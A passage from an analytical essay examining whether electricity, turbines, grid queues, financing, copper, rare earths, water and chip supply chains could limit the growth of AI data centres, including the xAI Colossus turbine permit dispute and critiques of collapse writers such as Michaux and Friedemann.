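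The figures for present consumption are more useful in that dispute because they do not depend on any forecast. If the world's electricity supply fell by half, to 14,300 TWh, the AI-focused data centres of 2025 would need about 1.1% of what was left. If it fell by 90%, they would need 5.4%, a smaller share than all data centres now take in Virginia or Ireland. A society that had lost 90% of its electricity would have more urgent uses for the rest, and it might be unable to make new chips at all. If it gave up AI, it would be for those reasons, since the remaining power stations could still supply the data centres.

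## What data-centre construction shows about power shortages

Even where electricity is plentiful, a developer may wait years for the equipment or the grid connection needed to use it. Spencer and Singh describe what manufacturers and grid operators are doing to shorten the waits:

| What the developer needs | Wait | Efforts to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | two to three years | Siemens Energy has raised its manufacturing capacity by 20% |
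| Gas turbines | around five years | GE Vernova plans to raise its capacity to 24 GW a year by 2028, from 20 GW in mid-2026 |
| A grid connection | up to five to ten years in many places | Grid operators are asking for larger deposits and giving priority to projects that are ready |

Developers have finished very large sites despite these waits. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of "AI factories", data centres designed for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, or roughly doubled each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had the most power of any site in September 2026, with an estimated 946 MW for computing hardware, but the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had passed it by November. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site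 now under construction, to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

Power shortages have not made large AI sites impossible, but waits for power may have prevented a lot of growth. Nobody can observe how much companies would have built if power had been available immediately.

### The Texas queue

The queue of large customers waiting to connect to the Texas grid grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026. The grid's record demand is 85 GW.

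Data centres made up about three-quarters of the 2024 queue in Texas. At the same share, the 2026 queue would include more than 170 GW of them, far more than anyone could pay for or equip soon. At $45,000 per kilowatt, as in the earlier cost example, 170 GW would cost about $7.7 trillion, about twice what the IEA expects the whole world to invest in data centres between 2026 and 2030. Memory chip supply limits the world to about 25 GW of new AI servers a year, or about 30 GW of data centres after adding a fifth for cooling and other overhead. Texas would therefore need nearly six years of the world's entire production.

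Besides filing several requests for one project, developers tend to ask for more power than they will use. Spencer and Singh cite an EPRI finding that the largest companies' data centres use an average of 75% of their reserved grid capacity over a year, and smaller shared data centres use 57%.

Grid connection requests for projects that are never built still delay real ones, because a grid operator has to study each request to check whether the grid can safely supply it. Stricter rules could shorten this administrative part of the wait without new power plants. The rest of the wait is for construction, because a 1 GW data centre may need new power lines and generators.

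### Why on-site gas plants need so many turbines

Developers who do not want to wait for the grid can generate their own electricity, usually with gas turbines. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) surveys more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW and finds that the largest are AI campuses whose developers intend to run their own off-grid power supplies. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to track 50 GW of planned on-site plants and found that, in February 2026, construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity. Only about 5% was complete or nearly so, the same as a year earlier.

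A plant that serves a single customer needs spare turbines, because each one is out of action for 5–15% of the year. On a large grid, other power stations cover for it. Suppose a data centre needs 1 GW and its owner buys 100 MW turbines that each work 95% of the time and break down independently of one another. Ten turbines would be enough if they all ran, but the chance of that at any given moment is only

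0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Adding spares quickly reduces the time during which the site is short of power:

| Turbines | Overbuild | Time per year with less than 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | about 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 30% | 27 hours |
| 14 | 40% | 4 hours |
| 15 | 50% | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 60% | 3 minutes |

Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes a year without it. Meeting that target takes 16 turbines in this example. Spencer and Singh's own analysis puts the extra capacity needed at 30% to 70%, or more if the turbines are unreliable. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so some sites also need stored diesel.

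Gas turbines respond too slowly to follow sudden changes in an AI data centre's power demand. At one site, a training job raised demand from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical small turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output, and once running it can change its output by only about half its capacity per minute. Operators use batteries to cover the difference between demand and turbine output.

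All this makes on-site power expensive. Spencer and Singh put the cost at $180–220 per megawatt-hour with turbines that work 85% of the time, compared with as little as $60 for grid electricity in Texas and Louisiana. An AI company can afford this more easily than most companies can. In the earlier example of a data centre's costs, paying $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $80 would add about $1,050 a year per kilowatt, or 11% of the total, while leaving the finished data centre idle would waste $9,000 a year per kilowatt.

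The turbines are harder to get. American customers ordered about 54 GW of them in 2025, a little over 40% of the world total, which implies worldwide orders of roughly 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50–60 GW a year. Data-centre developers directly placed only about a tenth of the American orders, so data centres were not the main cause of the shortage, though utilities in states with many data centres ordered far more. Overbuilding adds to the shortage, because each gigawatt of computing takes up to 1.7 GW of turbine capacity.

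Spencer and Singh expect 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide by 2030, enough to power 9–20 GW of data centres. In the United States, that would cover 6–13% of the growth in data-centre capacity, so most new sites will still need the grid. Other manufacturers may help a little. For example, Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, plans to make 2 GW of turbines a year by 2028.

### How xAI powered Colossus

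Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest data centre to have relied mainly on its own generators. xAI, now part of SpaceX, ran it on more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025. The economist Paul Krugman writes in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* that 35 turbines operated there without permits or the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. In July 2025 the county issued permits for 15 of them despite local protests. xAI scaled back the turbines once it had a 150 MW grid connection, with 150 MW of batteries as backup.

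For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline, the company emailed the state regulator about its plans on 25 July 2025 and installed the first three turbines on 1 August. In the days between, the regulator told xAI that it needed no air permit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) explains that the regulator classed the turbines as mobile because they sat on trailers, and as temporary because each would stay for less than a year.

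By December, xAI had installed 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, found from court and state records that the number of turbines without permits later peaked at 69. Some of xAI's Mississippi generators are converted jet engines (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*).

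The turbines stand half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group representing xAI's opponents in court. The group says the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are potential maximums, not measurements. xAI told SuperTalk, a Mississippi news outlet, that its turbines have advanced emission controls and that local air quality meets federal standards. Residents have also sued over the noise, which Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) describes as nearly constant.

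In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency ruled that turbines of this kind need permits. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* includes thermal drone footage of the turbines running after the ruling. The Mississippi regulator replied that the decision still belonged to the states.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the federal Clean Air Act in April. The Justice Department sided with the company and tried to end the case, but the court refused on 19 October. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP. On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources.

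The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A year-long violation would cost xAI about $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. At the IEA's price for AI data centres, Colossus 2 cost around $43 billion, so xAI could treat even the larger fine as a cost of building quickly. The NAACP has also asked for an order to switch the turbines off, which would be much more serious for xAI.

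Under an agreement with the state, xAI must remove all 69 turbines by July 2027, and it had removed 11 by the end of August 2026. The Memphis Flyer reports that a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines will replace them. Mississippi granted the plant's air permit in March, and the state's permit board upheld that decision after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

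Even the permanent plant will probably not supply enough power for Colossus 2. With an overbuild of 30%, it could reliably supply about 920 MW, but the site's computers can already draw 946 MW, not counting cooling, and Epoch AI expects that to rise to 1,531 MW in 2027. xAI will therefore need a large grid connection or more turbines.

xAI's Colossus sites show that a rich company can avoid waiting for a grid connection if it can get small turbines and a regulator is willing to exempt them. Few other developers could do the same at this scale, because manufacturers cannot supply enough turbines and a court has now rejected the exemption xAI relied on.

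### China has power but lacks chips

China builds power plants much faster than the United States. In 2024 it added more than 400 GW of generating capacity, compared with about 50 GW in the United States. Much of China's new capacity was solar, which yields far less energy per gigawatt than a gas plant, so growth in electricity use is a better comparison. China's consumption rose by about 600 TWh that year, more than all the world's data centres use. The IEA expects American data centres to use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase that China's consumption would match in about five months at that pace.

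Yet China's AI sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a large Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the site's power at 170 MW, nearly a fifth of Colossus 2's. Huawei's chips therefore seem to need at least around twice as much power for the same computing. China can supply that power, but it has too few advanced chips. Spencer and Singh also report that senior officials have warned against overinvestment in data centres and that developers have cancelled many projects.

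China's example suggests that the American queues are not a sign that the world is running out of energy. The United States built little new generation during many years of flat demand, and its factories, utilities and regulators are now struggling to speed up. Collapse writers can still argue that China's growth will not last, because more than half of its electricity still comes from coal.

### Local opposition, electricity prices and Krugman's "energy wall"

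Opposition can stop a data-centre project that has both money and equipment. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects, about as much as the five largest technology investors spent in an average quarter of that year. This comparison exaggerates the damage, because a project's budget is spent over several years.

The opposition has since spread. Voters across the United States "overwhelmingly rejected" data-centre projects and initiatives in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). Around the same time, Musk announced two more data centres in Southaven. Local votes can push construction towards places that welcome it, such as Southaven, but only a state or national ban would leave developers with nowhere to build.

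Fear of higher electricity bills is one reason for the opposition. Spencer and Singh find that new data centres can raise prices where supply is already tight, but can lower them where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs of power stations and lines. If a utility builds a power station for a data centre that later closes, households may have to help pay for it. Regulators or utilities in 24 states have approved or proposed protections such as exit fees and minimum payments lasting up to 20 years, but these do not always cover the full cost. Harress writes that in Louisiana, officials at the utility Entergy have backed away from promises that customers would not pay for the infrastructure that serves one enormous project.

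Krugman argued in 2025 that AI could run into an "energy wall". He wrote that the American grid could not supply all the data centres that companies were building, and he cited Memphis as an example of what happens when companies supply their own power. If companies realised that they could not power their data centres, they might suddenly stop investing. This could cause a recession, because spending on information-processing equipment had accounted for more than half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025.

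Companies have kept investing so far. The leading cloud companies announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026, to $715 billion, and the capacity of AI sites has continued to grow quickly. Krugman was right that on-site power would cause pollution and conflict, but companies have been more willing to tolerate both than he expected. The limit he describes is also a shortage of power stations rather than fuel, so it would ease as utilities built more of them.

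### Money could run out before fuel

The IEA's projection of data-centre growth requires $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, or an average of $780 billion a year. The cloud companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, which is more than the entire US energy sector invested in 2024. To meet the projection, the industry has to keep spending at roughly its 2026 rate through 2030.

Spencer and Singh estimate that this spending will absorb almost all the cash the biggest companies generate in 2026. AI companies borrowed around $200 billion in 2025, and they will need much more from lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds quickly. The smaller companies that rent out AI computing gained about $500 billion in market value between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of it by February 2026.

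A loss of confidence could halt construction within months, while gas fields and coal mines usually decline over years. It would also relieve some of the physical shortages, since developers would cancel turbine orders and leave the queues for grid connections. Energy equipment accounts for about a fifth of the $3.9 trillion investment, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 20%. The industry could probably manage that more easily than a refusal by lenders to finance new sites.

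Krugman compares the AI boom to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which ended in a bust and a recession even though the technology later delivered nearly everything its advertisements had promised. The optical cables laid during that boom could sit unused until customers came. AI chips wear out much sooner, so a long financial slump would reduce working computing capacity as well as stop its growth.

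### Which obstacles could become absolute limits

At present, all of these obstacles limit how fast power capacity can grow. Factories can make more transformers and turbines, utilities can build more lines, and officials and investors can reverse their decisions. A limit on growth can become a ceiling on total capacity once equipment wears out, but for gas turbines that ceiling is high. If manufacturers never made more than 60 GW a year and each turbine lasted 30 years (a round number, for illustration), the world's stock would level off at 1,800 GW. The top of the IEA's range for on-site plants in 2030, 27 GW, is 1.5% of that.

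Gas is the one input here that can run out, but the power plants supplying US data centres would need only about 4–6% of the country's gas production in 2030, and AI companies can outbid most other gas users.

Today's delays could still stop advanced AI if industrial decline began before the delayed data centres got power. But a developer who joined one of the slowest queues in 2026 would get power by about 2036, around five years before Nakaya and Matsushima project that world oil production will peak. The argument that power shortages will hold AI back until industrial decline ends it therefore needs evidence that the decline will come earlier or that the queues will get much longer.

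## Estimates of the minerals and water that AI needs

Turbine makers, utilities and data-centre builders all need metal to clear those queues. To find out whether there is enough, researchers draw up a mineral inventory. They multiply the material in one unit of equipment, such as the tonnes of copper in a megawatt of data centre, by the capacity that companies plan to build. Then they compare the result with annual production, reserves and resources. Reserves are the deposits worth mining at today's prices with today's technology. Resources also include deposits that might become worth mining later and, in some estimates, ones that geologists expect to exist but have not found.

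Mines produced 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and reserves were 980 million tonnes, according to the US Geological Survey data sheet *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). The survey's latest assessment put identified resources at 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources at 3.5 billion.

### How much copper data centres need

Fricke (2025), in *Resource Consumption of Data Centers and AI*, puts the copper in a megawatt of data centre at 27 to 33 tonnes, a rule of thumb from the business press. The IEA's projected rise in data centres' electricity use, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, is an extra 465 TWh a year, or 53 GW running around the clock. If the new sites use 60% of their capacity on average, developers have to build

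53 / 0.6 ≈ 88 GW in five years, or about 18 GW a year.

At 30 tonnes per megawatt, the copper comes to

18,000 MW × 30 tonnes = 540,000 tonnes a year,

which is 2.3% of the world's mine output in 2025. The range from 27 to 33 tonnes gives 2.1% to 2.6%.

The IEA's own estimate is 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* gives a higher estimate of 1.1 million tonnes a year by 2030, which it puts at close to 3% of world demand. That amount would be nearly 5% of current mine output. None of these figures includes all the copper in the power lines and power stations that data centres need. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites an estimate of 4.3 million tonnes by 2035 for data centres and nearby power infrastructure together. If that is a running total, it equals about ten weeks of current mine output.

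A thousand gigawatts of data centres, roughly eleven times what the world has now, would contain about 30 million tonnes of copper, or 3% of world reserves. Recyclers can recover the copper from demolished sites and use it again without loss of quality.

Copper is also a tiny part of what a data centre costs. At the 2025 average price of about $9,700 a tonne, the 30 tonnes in a megawatt of AI data centre cost about $290,000, out of a total of around $45 million. If copper became ten times as expensive, the data centre would cost about 6% more. Most other buyers would stop buying copper long before the price rose that far.

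### Why reserves do not give a date of exhaustion

Dividing copper reserves by annual mine output does not predict when copper will run out, because reserves can grow. They tripled from 325 million tonnes in 1995 to about a billion in 2023, while annual output more than doubled. In 1995 the division gave 31 years, which implied that copper would run out in 2026. With reserves of 980 million tonnes and annual output of 23 million, it now gives about 43 years, which implies a date around 2068. The figures come from *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025), a study for the French Institute of International Relations.

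Reserves grow when drilling around known deposits confirms more ore worth mining, when technology improves, and when the price rises. Copper's price has roughly doubled since the 1990s after inflation, which turned a lot of low-grade rock into reserves, so part of the increase is a sign that copper has become harder to get. Simon Michaux, a researcher at the Geological Survey of Finland, points out that reserves can also shrink: if mining became more expensive without fossil fuels, companies might have to abandon deposits that are profitable today. Anyone who expects energy to become scarce should expect some of this, in which case the 43-year estimate could as easily be too high as too low.

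Ore grades are a better guide to depletion. The average grade of mined copper ore fell from 1.7% in 1930 to 0.7% in 2010. Philibert and Arndt put it at 0.58% now, so a mine must dig up and crush about 170 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, compared with about 60 tonnes in 1930. They stress that producing a tonne of copper took almost the same energy in 2010 as in 1930, about 70 gigajoules, because miners moved to huge open pits and better machines.

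But energy per tonne, which had fallen to 53 gigajoules by 1970, rose by 30% over the next forty years, so improvements in technology have not kept up with falling grades for some time. Philibert and Arndt expect further improvements to offset a decline in grade to 0.53% by 2050. They may well be right, since the expected decline is small, but the recent trend does not support them. Flanagan reports that lower grades are already cutting output at some mines, including several in the United States.

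Mines also take much longer to open than data centres, which take two or three years to build. Major copper mines that opened in the past two decades took an average of 16 years from discovery to production, so at that pace a deposit found today would start to yield copper in about 2042. The IEA expects existing and announced mines to produce 25% less copper than the world will need in 2035. A year earlier, it projected a 30% shortfall.

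This gap limits how fast copper can be supplied. It doesn't mean that a quarter of buyers will go without, because prices will rise, some companies will open mines that they have not yet announced, and others will use less copper. Aluminium already replaces copper in many power cables, although an aluminium cable must be about 20–40% thicker to carry the same current, which can be awkward in a cramped server rack. Philibert and Arndt cite an estimate that using 20% less copper in buildings would cut world demand by 5.4% by 2050. That is more than twice the share that the IEA expects data centres to need in 2030.

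### Michaux's case against replacing fossil fuels

The best-known mineral inventory among collapse writers is Michaux's estimate of how much metal it would take to replace every car, truck, ship, boiler and power station that burned fossil fuels in 2018. In the peer-reviewed version, *Estimation of the quantity of metals to phase out fossil fuels* (2024), he calculates that the new system would need 48,940 TWh of extra electricity a year, mostly from wind and solar power, and then adds up the metals in the equipment. The Geological Survey of Finland's *The estimates show the magnitude of the challenge* summarizes his conclusion that mining, reserves, resources and recycling could not supply enough metal for even the first generation of this equipment.

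Nearly everything depends on storage. Wind and sunlight vary, and Michaux assumes that giant batteries will cover the shortfalls. He calculates the copper needed for four sizes of battery storage:

| Storage | Battery capacity (TWh) | Copper for the whole system (million tonnes) | Multiple of 2022 reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 26 | 284 | 0.3 |
| 48 hours plus 10% | 226 | 697 | 0.8 |
| 28 days | 2,876 | 6,165 | 7 |
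| 12 weeks | 8,629 | 18,033 | 20 |

Michaux writes that copper reserves fall short in all four cases, but by his own numbers they are enough for the first two. With six hours of storage, demand exceeds reserves for only two of the six metals he compares, lithium and cobalt, and it stays well within known resources for both. He considers six hours far too little because countries must store summer energy for winter, and he thinks the right figure is close to 12 weeks.

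CleanTechnica's *Simon Michaux's Purple Delusion* (2025), a furious attack on his work, says the 12 weeks come from misreading a study of Germany that found a need for 24 days. That correction alone doesn't make the transition feasible. In Michaux's model, each extra terawatt-hour of batteries adds about 2 million tonnes of copper, so 24 days of storage would still require about 5.3 billion tonnes, or six times the reserves.

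The more damaging objection is that nobody would use batteries for this. Ahmed's *Energy transformation won't be derailed by lack of raw materials* quotes Christian Breyer, an energy researcher in Finland whose hour-by-hour model of 145 regions needs only about five hours of battery storage on average. Other methods can store energy for longer, such as pumped hydro, which uses spare electricity to pump water uphill and recovers the energy when the water flows back down. Michaux calls suitable sites too rare, but Ahmed points to an Australian atlas of 616,000 possible sites with room for 23,000 TWh, more than two and a half times Michaux's largest buffer. Many of the sites would be too expensive or unpopular, but a small fraction would be enough.

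Ahmed also accuses Michaux of trying to replace all the energy in fossil fuels, including the part that engines waste as heat. This criticism is weaker, because Michaux did allow for the waste. In a passage that Ahmed quotes, Michaux assumes that engines turn only 25% of their fuel into useful work. After debating Michaux on a podcast, Ahmed wrote in *Debating the transition* that Michaux's entire argument rested on the claims about battery storage, and the table supports this.

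The comparison with resources errs in both directions. Michaux puts the world's copper resources at 2.1 billion tonnes, but Flanagan explains that this figure includes 600 million tonnes already mined. Michaux also leaves out the 3.5 billion tonnes that geologists expect to find. He concedes that "Reserves are not static" and that exploration could in theory close the gap, but argues that there is too little time, since only one or two of every thousand discoveries become working mines. This argument is stronger than the one about totals, and it implies that the transition would be slow rather than impossible.

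### What a failed transition would mean for AI

Michaux's inventory describes the industrial system of 2018, and AI needs only a small part of that. If the world's data centres had to run entirely on new clean power in 2030, they would use 950 TWh, or 1.9% of the electricity in his plan. If he is also right about storage, a proportional share of the copper in his plan would be about 120 million tonnes with 28 days of storage and 350 million with 12 weeks, which is 12% and 36% of today's reserves. Both figures are too high because they include a share of the metal in the world's electric vehicles.

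There is enough copper in the ground for that, but all the world's mines would need more than five years to produce even 120 million tonnes. Other buyers would also want that copper. Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* notes that AI hardware, power grids, renewables and electric cars draw on the same supplies of copper and gallium.

If the energy transition failed for lack of metal, the world would probably depend on fossil fuels for longer, have less energy, or both. Either way, AI companies could still outbid most other users for electricity. To conclude from Michaux's work that AI cannot be sustained, collapse writers would also have to argue that fossil fuels will run short and that governments will direct what remains to other uses.

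### Gallium, rare earths and control over refining

For minerals used in smaller amounts, the main risk is that refining is concentrated in one country. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* reproduces the IEA's estimates of what all data centres, including those that do little AI work, will need in 2030. The IEA gives these needs as shares of world demand in 2024, so their shares of 2030 demand will be lower if other demand grows.

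| Material | Data centres' needs in 2030 as a share of 2024 world demand | China's share of world refining |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2% | 48% |
| Silicon | 2% | 80–90% |
| Rare earths | 3% | over 90% |
| Gallium | 11% | 99% |

The copper refining share follows from Flanagan's figures, and the shares for silicon and rare earths come from Van de Graaf and the IEA. The gallium figure also comes from the IEA, as reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Data center energy consumption set to double by 2030 to 945TWh*.

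Despite their name, rare earths are fairly common. Philibert and Arndt write that their ores are about as rich as copper ores and that geologks know of promising deposits on every continent. After China restricted exports in 2010, mines in other countries grew to supply about 30% of the world's needs, but refineries did not keep up. The IEA expects that by 2035 mines outside the leading producing country could yield nearly 50,000 tonnes a year, but refineries there could process less than 40,000 tonnes, and factories could turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metals, alloys and magnets. Data centres use rare earths mainly in cooling fans, according to Van de Graaf.

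Copper follows the same pattern to a lesser degree. China mines 8% of the world's copper but refines almost half, while Chile mines three times as much as it refines.

Companies recover gallium, which goes into chips and power electronics, as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, so a higher gallium price does little to increase the amount of ore they process. They can equip more refineries to extract it, but the output of aluminium and zinc limits how much they can recover. A long industrial decline that shrank the aluminium industry would lower that limit.

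Depletion or decline would have to remove almost nine-tenths of the gallium supply before supply fell below what data centres need. A government whose refineries produce 99% of the world's supply can cut off more than that in a day, and China has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and some rare earths. Other countries can respond by building their own refineries, which takes years and costs more, but no geological limit prevents it.

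### Water

Data centres use water directly when cooling towers evaporate it to carry heat away, and indirectly through the power stations, chip factories and mines that supply them. Van de Graaf writes that the indirect use is larger, because power stations consume far more water than the data centres themselves.

Fricke gives a range of 1 to 9 litres for each kilowatt-hour a data centre uses, and a typical figure of 26 million litres a year per megawatt, which works out at about 3 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, all the world's data centres together would have used

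485 billion kWh × 3 litres ≈ 1.5 trillion litres,

or 1.5 cubic kilometres, in 2025. People take about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and the ground, mostly for farming, so the data centres' direct share is about 0.04%. If indirect use were four times as large again, the total would still be under 0.2%. This understates the burden somewhat, since cooling towers evaporate their water and many other users return part of theirs.

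Mining the copper for a 1 GW site adds little to the site's total water use. Each kilogram of copper takes 50 to 100 litres of water to mine, so the one-time total equals what the site's cooling uses in three to six weeks.

World totals are a poor guide to whether a particular town has enough water, because water is heavy and cheap and is rarely worth the expense of moving far. At Fricke's typical rate, a 1 GW site would use about 71 million litres a day, roughly what 240,000 Americans use at home. In a dry county, that could exceed what the local supply can spare.

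Two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in water-stressed regions, according to Van de Graaf. Developers evidently care more about cheap power and fast connections than about water, and they have been able to get the water even where residents object. When they can't, they can install cooling systems that recirculate their water and release heat through dry radiators, though these use somewhat more electricity. They can also build elsewhere, because data centres can serve distant users. A local water shortage therefore affects where companies build data centres much more than how many they build.

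Chip makers have fewer options for avoiding water shortages than data centre developers, who can build in another county. Chip factories need vast amounts of extremely pure water, and TSMC's most advanced ones are in Taiwan. Fricke notes that when drought forced the island to ration water in 2021, rice farmers and chip makers competed for the same supply. Building another factory and training people to run it would take years.

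## Maps of the chip supply chain and its single points of failure

A new chip factory needs machines and materials that only a handful of companies can make. Governments and researchers map this supply chain by listing the steps of production, the companies that carry out each one, and the countries where they do it. For an AI accelerator, the main steps are roughly these:

| Step | Who does it | Time to add capacity |
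|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Five main companies, two of them Japanese with about half the market | Two to three years for a new factory |
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, 100% | Nearly two decades for ASML to develop the first ones |
| Making the processor | Mostly TSMC; Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips | Two to five years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | About two years for a new factory |
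| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | About a year for a large expansion |

The memory figures are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). They add up to 101% because of rounding. The figures for the other steps are older and less exact.

### From quartz to a finished accelerator

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around one town in North Carolina. They grow the silicon into a single crystal, 99.9999999% pure, and saw it into discs 30 centimetres wide. According to Friedemann's *The Fragility of Microchips*, a chip factory then puts each wafer through about 450 processes, which involve several thousand steps and take up to four months. Workers cannot repair most mistakes, so a single wrong step near the end can ruin a chip.

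The hardest process is lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern. The finest patterns need EUV light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that produce it. Energyskeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*, Friedemann's summary of a 2022 book by the historian Chris Miller, describes how they work. A laser hits tiny drops of tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss, the smoothest objects anyone has made, then direct the light. The laser alone has 457,329 parts. ASML makes only about 15% of the machine's components and buys the rest from several thousand companies, often with no alternative supplier for the key ones.

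TSMC uses these machines to make nearly all AI accelerators. In an interview with the investment firm William Blair, Miller compared Taiwan, which makes 90% of the most advanced chips, with Saudi Arabia, which produces 10–15% of the world's oil. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts only the most advanced chips but all oil. Miller's book puts Taiwan's share of all new computing power at 37%, but the 90% figure is the relevant one for AI accelerators.

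During packaging, TSMC mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory and connects them. Spencer and Singh report that a shortage of packaging capacity limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, until memory became the tighter limit. TSMC had planned to double its packaging capacity that year, while a new memory factory would have taken far longer to build.

### Friedemann's case that chips will fail early

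Friedemann, who worked as a systems engineer in the computer industry, has argued for twenty years that computers will be among the first things to disappear as fossil fuels decline. In *Peak Resources and the Preservation of Knowledge* (2006), she calls computers the top card in a house of cards. Chip-making depends on the electricity grid, the chemical industry, shipping and world trade, and a partial failure in any of these can be enough to stop it. She writes that "the assembly line stops" if the only supplier of a pure chemical or a machine goes out of business.

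Some simple arithmetic shows how powerful this argument could be. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 inputs that each come from a single supplier, and each supplier has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all of them get through the year is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If industrial decline raised each supplier's yearly risk of failure to 1%, the chance of a year with no supplier failures would fall to 0.004%, and the factory could expect about ten failures a year. Chip makers might therefore be unable to cope with a decline that most industries could tolerate.

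Friedemann also stresses that chip factories need uninterrupted power. In an article on outages, she lists a half-hour power cut that cost Samsung more than $43 million and a 0.07-second disturbance that damaged production at a Toshiba factory in 2010. A factory can take a week or more to restart, so she concludes that chip-making could not survive rolling blackouts. She considers on-site power stations too expensive, at $100–400 million for a factory that uses 60 megawatts.

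That price looks affordable next to the $10–20 billion cost of an advanced factory, to which the power station would add 0.5–4%. Some chip makers have already built their own, according to *Bringing energy efficiency to the fab* (Chen, Gautam and Weig). Short disturbances are also less damaging than the Toshiba example suggests. After a power failure in Taiwan, the hardware news site TechPowerUp reported that voltage had dropped at some TSMC factories for 0.4 to 1 second, and that TSMC expected a negligible effect on production. Samsung's $43 million was less than 0.1% of a year's sales at its chip division. But an on-site power station still needs fuel, and it doesn't help suppliers elsewhere that have lost power.

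The financial part of the argument is harder to answer. Developing EUV lithography took decades and tens of billions of dollars, and companies could afford it only because they sold chips to the whole world. ClubOrlov (2021), the blog of the collapse writer Dmitry Orlov, adds that economies of scale push production of each chip into a single factory. If a poorer world bought far fewer phones, cars and computers, chip makers might not be able to pay for the next generation.

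They could still make the current one as long as sales covered wages, materials and repairs. The market would also have to shrink a great deal. Sales of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, came to more than $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A $20 billion memory factory therefore cost about ten days of the industry's sales, or about six weeks at the sales rate of a year earlier.

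Twenty years of chip-making growth do not refute Friedemann, because the oil decline she expected has not started. The essayist Gwern similarly argues that chips have improved over the industry's six-decade history with generous government support and no major war in Japan, Taiwan or the United States, so nobody knows how well they would keep improving under worse conditions.

In *Motherboards*, Friedemann now names diesel as the weak point, because every supply chain uses trucks, trains or ships. Yet chips are so light and valuable that their makers could pay many times today's price for transport. Diesel matters more for the heavy goods earlier in the chain, such as ore, steel and bulk chemicals.

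### How long a stoppage would last

A map shows how concentrated each step is, but Friedemann's conclusion also depends on how quickly customers could replace a supplier that failed. Production stops only if that takes longer than stocks last:

length of stoppage = time to find a replacement − time that stocks last.

A map of the chip supply chain looks the same whether losing a supplier would stop production for months or not at all. If factories hold three months' supply of a chemical and another company can replace the main supplier's output within two months, production continues. If the replacement takes a year, production stops for nine months.

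Friedemann's own list of past accidents gives some idea of how long recovery takes. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, the car-chip maker Renesas expected to need four months to return to its previous output. A fire at a Hynix memory factory in China in September 2013 raised DRAM prices by 35%, and analysts expected normal supply to return the following year. In 2007 some analysts feared that a power cut at Samsung would destroy a month's output of flash memory, but the lines were fully working the next day. All these companies could draw on a working economy for repair crews and spare parts. In a general decline, many suppliers might need help at once.

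### The memory shortage of 2025 to 2027

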